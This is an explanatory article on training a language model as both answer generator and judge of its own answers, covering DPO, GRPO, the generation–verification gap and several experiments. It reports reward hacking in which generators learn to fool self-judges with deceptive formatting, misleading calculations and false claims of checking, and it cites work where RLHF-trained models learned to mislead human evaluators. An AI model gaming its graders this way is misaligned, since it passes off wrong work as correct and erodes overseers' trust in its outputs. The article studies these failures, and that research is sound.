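# Self-play with one language model as both generator and judge: how the roles adapt to each other and what goes wrong

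## How one model is trained in two or more roles

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers first train it on a huge body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions or solve problems. This later training needs a signal that separates better outputs from worse ones, which can come from human raters, a second model trained on human ratings, or a program that checks answers. In self-play, the model being trained does part of this work itself, by grading its own answers or writing the problems it solves.

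In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 papers on self-improving systems and classified 340 of them as work on training with self-generated data, rewards or teaching signals. Of those, 69% appeared in 2026. They reserve the word "verifier" for a checker that is guaranteed to be sound, such as a proof checker, and use "judge" for a model that grades without that guarantee.

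### Roles

A role consists of a prompt and a reward. The prompt sets the task, for example "solve this problem" or "here is a problem and an answer, score the answer out of five". The reward is the number that training is meant to raise for the network's responses to that prompt. One network can therefore fill several roles with no change to its architecture. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) do this with two prompt templates and Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters.

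Four roles are common in these systems. The generator writes answers, and the judge grades an answer or picks the better of two. The proposer, also called the challenger, questioner or conjecturer, writes problems, and the solver attempts them. Some systems combine more than two roles, such as *J-Zero* (2026), which has a challenger, a solver and a judge. In nearly all of these systems, the reward for one role depends on what another role writes, so a change in one role changes what the other learns from.

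### Learning from preferred answers

Most of the training methods here start from the same objective, a reward minus a penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $r$ the reward, and $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ the probability that the model being trained assigns to $y$ given $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually from before this stage of training. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers sampled from the trained model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the trained model shifts towards answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty.

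*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for penalizing a model as it drifts from its starting version. A learned reward is accurate only near the kind of text it was fitted on, and without the penalty a model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The first reason also applies to a model that grades itself, because a model that judges ordinary answers well may judge strange ones badly.

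Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), reaches this objective without a separate reward model. The best policy under the penalized objective is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for $r$ shows that the difference in reward between two answers equals $\beta$ times the difference in their log-ratios $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. So pairs of answers are enough, one preferred ($y_w$) and one rejected ($y_l$), and training minimizes

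$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss with $\beta = 0.1$ falls to about 0.63. Each update pushes hardest on the pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Nothing in the formula depends on who did the labelling. Rafailov and colleagues had human preferences in mind, but the loss accepts the model's own verdicts just as readily.

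Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, feed it exactly those. They start from Llama 2 70B, an open model of 70 billion parameters (most experiments in this field use models between 1.7 and 14 billion), and first fine-tune it on human-written answers and on examples of grading. They kept a grading example only where the scores ranked the answers as human raters had. One round then runs as follows:

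1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model, now under a grading prompt that awards up to five points for qualities such as relevance and clarity, scores every answer three times, and the average counts.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair. If their scores are equal, the pair is dropped.
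5. DPO on these pairs produces the next model, which acts as both generator and judge in the next round.

Suppose the four averages are 3.0, 4.3, 3.7 and 2.3. The second answer becomes $y_w$, the fourth becomes $y_l$, and the other two are not used. The judge is reference-free, meaning it sees the question and the answer but no correct solution. After the initial fine-tuning, humans contribute nothing to the labels.

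Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), from Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, keeps a fixed outside target. It needs a set of prompts with human-written answers. In each round the current model writes its own answer to every prompt, and training produces a new model that can tell the two kinds of answer apart. With the logistic loss that Chen and colleagues chose, the formula is the DPO loss above, with the human answer always as $y_w$, the older model's answer always as $y_l$, and the older model as the reference. (In their experiments, on a 7-billion-parameter model, the "human" side was in fact a set of dialogues produced with OpenAI's models.)

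SPIN scores an answer without a grading prompt, using the log-ratio of the new model's probability for that answer to the older model's. Training the new model to score human answers above the older model's answers therefore also makes it write more like the human ones. The new model then replaces the older one and writes the answers for the next round. Training stops improving the model once the older model's answers follow the same distribution as the human ones, which is why Chen and colleagues say that fixed human data limits how good the model can get.

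The reference model also changes during training. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a paper on a software toolkit for this kind of training, describes how SPIN keeps the reference frozen within an iteration and then updates it to the newly trained weights. A penalty for diverging from this reference limits how much the model can change in one round, but doesn't directly limit the total change over many rounds. SPIN's human-written text still constrains that change, a constraint missing from a loop whose only target is the model's own verdict.

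### Learning from a group of scored answers

When every answer receives a score, as opposed to a place in a pair, researchers usually turn to reinforcement learning, and in recent work mostly to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to predict how much reward to expect, so that an answer earns credit only for beating the prediction. GRPO drops the second network and compares each answer with others to the same question. The model writes $G$ answers, these receive rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

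$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. For each token (a word or piece of a word) the quantity to maximize is

$$\min\!\big(\rho\,\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

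where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. The clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio further once it has moved by more than $\varepsilon$ in the rewarded direction. The reference penalty sits outside the advantage, which therefore stays a pure comparison between answers.

The table shows how much a single grade matters in a group of four answers to 17 × 6, where the correct answer is 102. The judge gives 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". In the left half of the table, the judge makes no mistakes. In the right half, it also accepts 112.

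| Answer | Reward, accurate judge | Advantage | Reward, one wrong acceptance | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |
| 112 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| 96 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 92 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |

With the accurate judge, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73. The mistake raises both the mean and the standard deviation to 0.5, so the correct answer and 112 each get (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1. Training then reinforces 112 as strongly as the correct answer instead of discouraging it, and the credit for the correct answer falls by more than 40%.

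The judge's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, here one in three. The judge–truth gap is its acceptance rate minus the true accuracy, here 50% minus 25%, or 25 percentage points. An experimenter measures the true accuracy using reference answers hidden from the model.

Some of the judge's errors do no harm in GRPO. If the judge adds one point to every answer's reward, the advantages stay the same because the mean also rises by one. If all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal, whether the answers are all right or all wrong. Errors do harm when the judge scores a wrong answer above others in its group.

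Most proposer–solver schemes also use GRPO. In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), both roles start from one base model and take turns training. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, describes the steps. The proposer writes a problem, and a frozen copy of the solver answers it several times. The most common answer becomes the label, so if six of ten attempts give 42, the label is 42 even if that is wrong. The proposer earns the most for problems on which the solver is most uncertain, with a penalty for near-duplicates in the same batch. The solver then takes its turn, training on a filtered set of these problems and earning 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise.

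Coding tasks allow more reliable labels because running a program gives its real output. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both sets and solves coding tasks, and Pu and colleagues use a similar loop. Their proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and the solver has to predict the output. They compare two rewards for the solver. The grounded reward is computed from something the model does not control, here the program's real output. The self-consistency reward is the share of the model's 16 answers that agree with the one being scored, so an answer that 12 of the 16 share earns 0.75 even if it is wrong.

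The proposer's reward in this loop is one minus the solver's pass rate over eight fresh attempts. An impossible task would therefore earn the maximum reward. This is one reason to place a data gate, a filter on which problems enter training, between the two roles. The strict gate used by Pu and colleagues admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice.

### How much the roles share

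With tied weights, two roles use the same parameters under different prompts, so every training step on one role also alters the other. For a small gradient step of size $\eta$ on the generator's objective $J_{\mathrm{gen}}$, the change in the judge's probability of a verdict $v$ is roughly

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(v\,|\,\text{judge prompt}) \approx \eta\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v\,|\,\text{judge prompt}) \cdot \nabla_\theta J_{\mathrm{gen}}$$

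If the two gradients point in similar directions, teaching the model to write a certain kind of answer also makes it more likely to accept that kind of answer. If they are at right angles, its judgments hardly change, and if they oppose each other, it becomes less likely to accept such answers. The algebra doesn't determine which case holds, so we need experiments to find out whether sharing weights helps or harms the judge.

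Some methods start both roles as copies of the same model, then train each copy separately. R-Zero does this, as does *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains a proposer and a solver of search questions. Training the solver doesn't change the proposer's weights, but it does change the proposer's later rewards, because a changed solver now attempts the same problems. The copies begin with the same mistakes but can diverge during training.

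When the judge is a frozen copy of the model, its verdicts still shape the generator's training, but that training doesn't change the judge. Its verdict on any given answer stays the same, apart from randomness in sampling. Its accuracy can still fall, because the generator's answers change during training and the judge may be less accurate on the new ones.

Real systems mix these arrangements. Yuan and colleagues compute all of a round's verdicts before the DPO step, so the judge is effectively frozen within a round but changes along with the generator between rounds. *DeepSeekMath* also tried an iterative variant with a separate reward model, which was retrained on the generator's latest answers plus 10% of older data, so the judge adapted to the generator without sharing its weights.

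### Co-adaptation and three failures

In ordinary reward hacking, the judge is fixed and only the generator changes. The judge's grades measure quality imperfectly, and the generator drifts towards answers that get higher grades than they deserve. Because the judge stays the same, an auditor could in principle map its weak spots just once.

Co-adaptation occurs when one role changes because it is trained against another role that is also changing or that shares its weights. Weak spots then move during training, so a week-old audit of the judge may already be out of date. Pu and colleagues likewise distinguish one optimizer exploiting a fixed proxy from two roles evolving together, where the proposer can supply tasks that speed up the solver's failure.

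Co-adaptation is also the goal of these methods. *Dr. Zero* describes how it should work. As the solver improves, the proposer earns less for easy questions and moves on to harder ones that give the solver something new to learn. But the two roles can also adapt to each other in useless ways while the reward still rises. The judge–truth gap therefore matters more than the reward curve, though measuring it requires evidence from outside the loop.

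Three failures need separate names, because a cure for one may do little for another. The examples are invented.

When the same network serves as generator and judge, the two roles can share errors. Suppose the generator is asked how many days February had in 1900 and answers 29, because it wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. The judge makes the same mistake and accepts the answer. Neither role has exploited the other. The error existed before training began, and the reward makes it more frequent. Freezing the judge would not help, because the frozen copy makes the same mistake.

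**The generator can learn to exploit the judge.** For example, a judge might give slightly higher scores to answers that end with "I checked this result by substitution". The generator produces the sentence by chance, earns a positive advantage, and after a few hundred steps appends it to every answer without checking anything. This failure grows with training and can happen whether the judge is frozen or changing. If the two roles share weights, the judge's bias toward the sentence may also strengthen.

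When one model is trained as both proposer and solver, the two roles can settle on a degenerate convention, in which they agree on answers that the problems don't support. Suppose both roles earn a reward when the solver's answer matches the one the proposer attached to the problem. The proposer begins to write puzzles such as "Anna has some apples and buys a few more; how many does she have?", always with 7 as the attached answer, and the solver learns to reply 7. Both roles then score perfectly without either misleading the other, but the convention is useless outside the training loop. It can form even if the model has made no earlier mistake about apples or arithmetic, as long as the reward depends on agreement and no external check rejects the puzzle.

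## The case for letting a model judge its own answers

Supporters of self-judging argue that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones more often than chance and learn from the difference, even though it will sometimes approve its own mistakes. For example, a student integrating a function has to find a technique that works, but can check the result just by differentiating it.

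The alternatives to self-judging have their own limits. Yuan and colleagues argue that human ability may limit how good a reward model trained on human preferences can become, and that a frozen reward model can't improve along with the generator. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add in *Mind the Gap* that human labels are expensive, and that a developer whose model is already among the strongest has no stronger model to use as a judge. A language model can also learn to judge, so training might improve its judgments along with its answers.

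### The generation–verification gap

Song and colleagues turn the idea that checking is easier into something measurable. Let $J(f)$ be the average true quality of the answers from a generator $f$, which is simply its accuracy when answers are either right or wrong. A judge $g$ gives each answer a score $\hat u_g(x,y)$, and a function $w$ turns that score into a weight. Reweighting the generator's answers gives a new distribution:

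$$f[w(\hat u_g)](y|x) \propto f(y|x)\, w(\hat u_g(x,y))$$

The generation–verification gap is the improvement that this reweighting brings:

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(\hat u_g)]) - J(f)$$

In the simplest case, the weight is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, so the gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. In self-judging, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

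Suppose a generator writes 100 answers, of which 40 are right. The judge is correct only 70% of the time, and its errors are independent of the generator's, meaning that it is just as likely to misjudge a right answer as a wrong one. It accepts 28 of the 40 right answers and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 46 accepted answers, 28 are right, or 61%. A mediocre judge has raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. (The judge–truth gap is a different quantity, here 46% minus 40%, or 6 points.)

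The judge multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The table shows the effect of the same judge on generators of different strength.

| Accuracy before filtering | Accuracy after filtering | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 11 | 12% |
| 40% | 61% | 21 | 35% |
| 70% | 84% | 14 | 48% |
| 90% | 95% | 5 | 55% |

The relative gap divides the improvement by the largest improvement that was still possible. Song and colleagues introduced it because a generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, however good the judge is.

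The independence of the errors matters more than the 70% figure. If the generator is right 70% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer is also right 70% of the time, but all its errors fall on the generator's wrong answers, so the gap is zero.

A positive gap only helps if training teaches the model to produce answers like the accepted ones. If the updated model's accuracy is within $\varepsilon$ of that of the accepted answers, one round of training raises the model's accuracy by at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$.

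Song and colleagues measured the gap in Qwen, Llama and Yi base models, which have had no training in following instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem and graded each answer once. On mathematics problems, the smallest Qwen-1.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama 2 7B had a gap of zero or less under nearly every grading method, although they solved some of the problems. Medium-sized and large models had a positive gap when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Under some grading methods, the relative gap also grew steadily with the amount of computation used in pre-training.

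These real gaps were much smaller than the one in the example. In one comparison using Qwen-2 72B, each of three grading methods raised accuracy by 2.1 to 2.5 points. Keeping only the answers that passed all three raised it by 3.7 points, so the methods made partly different mistakes.

Some tasks had almost no gap. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, and filtering changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point. Recognizing the right date of a battle takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. On 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles, where checking only requires looking for repeated digits, filtering raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 9% to 26% but had no effect on the 7-billion-parameter version's. So a model can be unable to check answers even when checking them is easy in principle.

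### Three iterations of self-rewarding

Yuan and colleagues ran the best-known test of this view in 2024. In their loop, Llama 2 70B writes four answers per prompt, grades them and trains on the best and worst. The loop began with a modest amount of human data from Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations. They took 3,200 prompts with highly rated human answers and built 1,630 grading examples from human rankings of answers in the same dataset. For the grading examples, people supplied only the rankings, and the model wrote the justifications and scores.

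With the grading prompt, the model adds up points for separate qualities and writes a short justification before giving the score. Before any training on grading examples, it ordered pairs of answers as humans had in 65.1% of cases with this prompt, but in only 26.6% with another five-point prompt, which described levels of quality to choose from.

Yuan and colleagues count three training iterations, the first of which is fine-tuning on human data. In the other two, the model trains on preference pairs based on its own judgments, with 3,964 pairs in the second iteration and 6,942 in the third.

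| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Mathematics, code and reasoning (out of 10) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 1 (human data) | 9.9% | 78.7% | 3.83 | 60.3% |
| Iteration 2 | 15.4% | 80.4% | 4.05 | 59.3% |
| Iteration 3 | 20.4% | 81.7% | 4.17 | 57.7% |

The model improved as both generator and judge on most measures. Its win rate, as graded by GPT-4, doubled over the two self-judged iterations. Its judging improved even though it saw no new grading examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest this happened because the model got better at following instructions in general, including instructions to grade.

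The judge's improvement is the more important result for this view, because a judge that improves along with the generator could keep the loop going. But most of the gain came from the human-derived grading examples, which raised agreement with human rankings by 13.6 points. The two self-judged iterations added only 3 points. The test also used answers written by humans, so it doesn't show how well the third model judged its own answers, which are what the loop trains on.

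Longer answers may also explain some of the measured improvement. Average length more than doubled between the first and third models, and graders tend to favour longer answers. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, later models beat the starting point by wider margins, but the researchers did the rating themselves. Gains were smallest in mathematics and reasoning, where a wrong answer is hardest to disguise, and accuracy on GSM8K fell slightly. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) likewise describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics and proposes grading each step of a solution. Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary and leave open whether reward hacking can happen in their loop.

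*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for iterative self-rewarding, but its reward is the log-probability that the current model gives to an answer. Training on this reward concentrates the model on answers it already favours. A written grade, by contrast, can in principle rank an unlikely answer first.

### Self-judging on puzzles and integrals

Mathematics allows a stricter test, because a program can check the answers the judge accepts. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B with GRPO, using a frozen copy of the same model to judge answers without a reference solution. The judge replied "correct" or "incorrect". It saw only the question and the text inside the answer tags, so that the generator couldn't sway it with surrounding commentary.

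Their first task was Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is (7 × 3) − 2. The researchers tried four grading prompts, from a simply worded one to a more explicit one designed to prevent reward hacking. Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers under every prompt. Under the three less explicit prompts, the generator later learned to get wrong answers accepted, and the judge's reward stopped matching the true reward. Simonds and colleagues list deceptive formatting and misleading calculations among the methods that worked against small judges. The most explicit prompt prevented this reward hacking throughout training. The generator trained with it improved by about 20% over the baseline, the same as one trained with a formal checker.

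This is good evidence that a 7-billion-parameter model can supply its own reward on a task that is easy to check. The results also depended heavily on the prompt, and the researchers used a formal checker to identify which prompts had failed. On a task without such a checker, all four reward curves could have suggested that training was working.

On simple integration problems, the generator kept improving even though the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of right ones. This matches the arithmetic of the gap, in which a noisy judge is still useful. The false-positive rate rose slowly during training, but some of the apparent false positives were correct answers in a format that the checking program couldn't read.

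Simonds and colleagues then had the model write 9,000 practice integrals, solve them and grade its own solutions. Its score on the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, rose by 8 points to 43%, just above the 42% of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024. The exam has 20 problems, so a one-point lead equals a fifth of a problem. Progress then levelled off, which the researchers attribute to the judge staying at the original model's level.

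In another experiment, GPT-4o judged a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning. The generator already outscored its judge on the exam, and training with this judge raised its score from 50% to 67%. A judge can therefore improve a generator that outperforms it, as expected from the gap. But the generator and judge were different models here, so they were less likely to share mistakes. GPT-4o was also harder to fool and less sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

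### Whether learning to judge improves the answers

If one network plays both roles, training it to judge could also make it a better generator. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the SPIN group) tested this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, using Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model to solve mathematics problems and another copy only to judge solutions.

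For the judging copy, the current model writes several answers to each problem, and a program labels them right or wrong by checking them against a reference answer. The researchers drop problems on which every answer is wrong and balance the rest so that half the answers are correct. The model then receives a problem with one of its own answers and judges whether the answer is right. It gets a reward when its verdict matches the label, and none for solving problems. Both copies train for 1,000 steps with GRPO.

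| Model size | Training | Accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks | Average tokens per answer | Accuracy when judging another model's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Solving | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% |
| 1.5 billion | Judging | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | Solving | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% |
| 3 billion | Judging | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | Solving | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% |
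| 7 billion | Judging | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% |

Models trained to judge answers solved problems about as accurately, on average, as models trained to solve them, and their answers were shorter. In terms of the gradient formula for tied weights, an update that helps the judge seems to help the generator too. But on AIME25, a hard set of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 18.1% after training to solve and only 11.7% after training to judge.

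Practice at solving didn't reliably improve judging. It raised judging accuracy by 0.4 points in the smallest model and 4.4 in the largest, but lowered it by 4.6 in the middle one. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve doesn't teach a model to judge, but in the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters, it helped almost as much as judging practice, which added 5.0 points. They didn't test larger models, so the asymmetry may be limited to small ones. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave a higher average accuracy than solving practice alone at all three sizes, reaching 40.3% for the largest model.

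These results support the claim that judging is a trainable skill with wider benefits. They don't show that a model can acquire the skill alone, because every label came from a reference answer. *ConsistRM* (2026) comes closer to showing this. It trains a judge without human feedback by rewarding consistency, and reports gains of 1.3 points for Qwen3-14B and 1.6 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. As in Yuan and colleagues' work, self-training improved the judge only slightly.

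### Self-critique in a production model

At least one laboratory, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has used self-judging to train a large released model. Its Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, far more than the models in most of these experiments. Moonshot wanted to apply reinforcement learning to tasks with no checkable answer, such as creative writing and research reports. For these tasks, the Kimi team writes, the model "acts as its own critic" and grades its outputs against written rubrics.

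The critic compares answers in pairs using rubrics. Some rubrics cover general qualities, such as clarity and a natural conversational tone. Others prevent known ways of gaming the critic, for example by forbidding an answer to open with praise for the question or to explain its own merits. Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may favour answers that sound confident even when the matter is uncertain.

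Even at this scale, Moonshot didn't rely on the model's judgment alone. Before reinforcement learning began, it trained the critic on preference data, some of it public and some its own. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the critic on answers to problems with checkable results, such as mathematics and code. The hope is that a critic corrected on mathematics will also judge essays better. Kimi K2's benchmark scores don't show whether it does, because they reflect the whole training process.

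### The condition on the judge's errors

Song and colleagues state that a positive gap is certain when, for every question, the judge's weights correlate positively with true quality across the generator's current answers. Each round of training changes those answers, so a judge that meets this condition at the start can fail it later.

In the earlier example, 40 of the 100 answers are right. If training makes the generator write exactly like the accepted answers, and the judge's errors are random each time and unrelated to the answer's content, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.3. Accuracy rises from 40% to 61% after one round, 78% after two and 89% after three.

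Now suppose that the errors are fixed, so that something in the answers themselves makes the judge always accept the same 18 wrong ones and reject the same 12 right ones. The first round still brings accuracy to 61%. But the generator then writes only the kinds of answer that the judge accepts, so the second round filters out nothing. Accuracy stays at 61% while the acceptance rate is 100%, a judge–truth gap of 39 points. Averaging several verdicts, as Yuan and colleagues do, reduces random errors but leaves fixed ones in place.

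Real loops look more like this second case. When Song and colleagues repeated the process on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. They also tracked diversity in the 7-billion-parameter model and found that it became less likely to get at least one right answer in a large number of attempts. They suggest that the judge may fail to recognize rare correct answers, so the model settles on wrong ones.

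The generator can also get worse instead of levelling off, because it can learn new kinds of wrong answer that the judge accepts, as it did under three of the four Countdown prompts. Suppose the judge still accepts 70% of the 40 right answers but now accepts 80% of the 60 wrong ones. Then only 28 of the 76 accepted answers are right. That is 37%, compared with 40% of all the answers, so training on the accepted ones makes the generator worse.

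## The case that a self-judge rewards convincing errors

The case against self-judging is that training against a judge that has no reference answer favours wrong answers that look right. Unless the judge solves the problem itself, it can only judge whether the answer looks correct.

In an example from *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters had to find the total. It correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A 7-billion-parameter judge gave this solution 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it. Every step but the last is right, so a judge would have to redo the addition to find the error.

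On a hard problem, a wrong answer that convinces the judge is easier to find than the correct one, and both earn the same reward. Training then moves the generator towards whichever accepted answers it can produce most easily. Supporters of self-judging could accept this, because they claim only that accepted answers are right more often than rejected ones. The dispute is over whether that remains true after the generator has trained on the judge's verdicts.

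Human judges have the same weakness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), models trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when the answers were wrong. Models trained on true correctness did this less, but their explanations in question answering were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to choose "unsure". Training can therefore improve either persuasiveness or correctness without improving the other.

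### The two errors behind the judge–truth gap

Let $a$ be the generator's true accuracy, FPR the judge's false-positive rate, and FNR its false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. Accepted answers are either right or wrong, so

$$\text{acceptance rate} = a(1-\mathrm{FNR}) + (1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

Subtracting $a$ gives the judge–truth gap:

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR} - a\,\mathrm{FNR}$$

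A self-play experiment by Zhou from July 2026, which Wang describes as the closest work to his own, supplies real values. At the start, the generator's accuracy was 0.209. The judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and 96.4% of right ones, so its false-negative rate was 3.6%. For 1,000 answers, this means:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 201 | 8 | 209 |
| Wrong | 515 | 276 | 791 |
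| Total | 716 | 284 | 1,000 |

The acceptance rate is 71.6%. The gap is 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507, or about 51 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from false positives.

This judge's verdicts are still somewhat informative. Of the 716 answers it accepts, 28% are right, compared with 21% of all answers, so the generation–verification gap is 7 points. If training only made the generator produce answers like the accepted ones, its accuracy would rise to 28%.

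But DPO trains on pairs, and here 72% of the accepted answers and 97% of the rejected ones are wrong. Many pairs must therefore contain two wrong answers, and every pair does if the generator always gets the question wrong. The model can only learn from these pairs which error the judge prefers.

A small gap between the share of answers the judge accepts and the share that are correct doesn't prove that the judge is good, because its two kinds of error can cancel out. If half the answers are correct and both error rates are 30%, the gap is zero. The errors don't cancel in training. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on arithmetic problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It corrupted correct rewards by a fixed amount and varied the split between rewarding wrong answers and withholding reward from right ones. The model ended up less accurate when more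 of the error came from rewarding wrong answers. Rewarding a wrong answer pushes the model towards the mistake, while withholding reward from a right answer only weakens the push towards it.

### Self-play on school mathematics

In Zhou's main experiment, Qwen3-4B was both generator and judge on problems from GSM8K. In each of two iterations, it wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. Each answer gave a final result and brief working, and the instructions turned off the model's usual long reasoning. The model then scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers that scored 0.5 or more counted as accepted. An accepted and a rejected answer to the same question formed a preference pair for DPO.

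The grading prompt told the judge to solve the problem independently, score the correctness of the final answer, and ignore any instructions written into that answer. But the judge's reply was limited to 256 tokens, which left little room to work out a solution.

Zhou measured true accuracy on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions. The figures below are averages over three runs with different random seeds.

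| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| True accuracy | 20.9% | about 20% |
| Judge–truth gap | 51 points | about 74 points |

The gap identity shows how much worse the judge had become at filtering out wrong answers. To accept 93.8% of answers overall, it must have accepted at least 92% of the wrong ones, even if it accepted every right one. The difference between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers fell from 31 points to 6. Keeping only the accepted answers would now raise accuracy by about one point, compared with seven at the start. Training had not made the generator any more accurate. The new errors also fooled judges from other model families, but a judge that had to commit to its own answer first accepted very few of them.

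Simonds and colleagues had prevented reward hacking on Countdown puzzles with an explicit grading prompt, but Zhou's strict prompt didn't prevent it on word problems. This may be because checking a word problem means working out again which arithmetic it calls for, while checking a Countdown solution takes only one line of arithmetic.

A control run used the same training method but rewarded an exact match with the reference answer. Based on this run, Zhou attributes the inflated acceptance rate to the judge's verdicts and not to DPO. Accuracy stayed about flat in the control as well, so the lack of improvement under self-judging can't be attributed to the judge's reward, although that reward did make the model appear to improve. With 128 questions and at most 96 training steps per iteration, the training may have been too small in scale to teach much mathematics.

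Zhou repeated the experiment with four sizes of Qwen3, testing each on a subset of 128 test questions. This subset is somewhat easier than the full test set, so the 4-billion-parameter model starts with higher accuracy here.

| Model size | Accuracy before | FPR before | Accuracy after | Acceptance after | Gap after (points) | Largest possible gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 18.0% | 67.3% | 15.9% | 79.4% | 64 | 84 |
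| 4 billion | 30.5% | 65.2% | 29.9% | 90.9% | 61 | 70 |
| 8 billion | 32.0% | 44.1% | 33.1% | 95.1% | 62 | 67 |
| 14 billion | 42.2% | 60.8% | 39.1% | 92.2% | 53 | 61 |

Larger models solved more problems but still showed the effect. The 8-billion-parameter model began with the lowest false-positive rate and ended with the highest acceptance rate. In self-play, a larger model is a better judge but can also generate more convincing errors, so this comparison can't separate the effects of those two changes.

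The effect was less consistent with a different model, Gemma-3-12B, which played both roles in five runs, each tested on 256 questions. In three runs, the acceptance rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy stayed near 24%, with no significant change. The false-positive rate in those runs rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. In the other two runs, the acceptance rate fell slightly. All five runs had the same starting model and settings, so whether the generator found errors that the judge accepted depended on chance.

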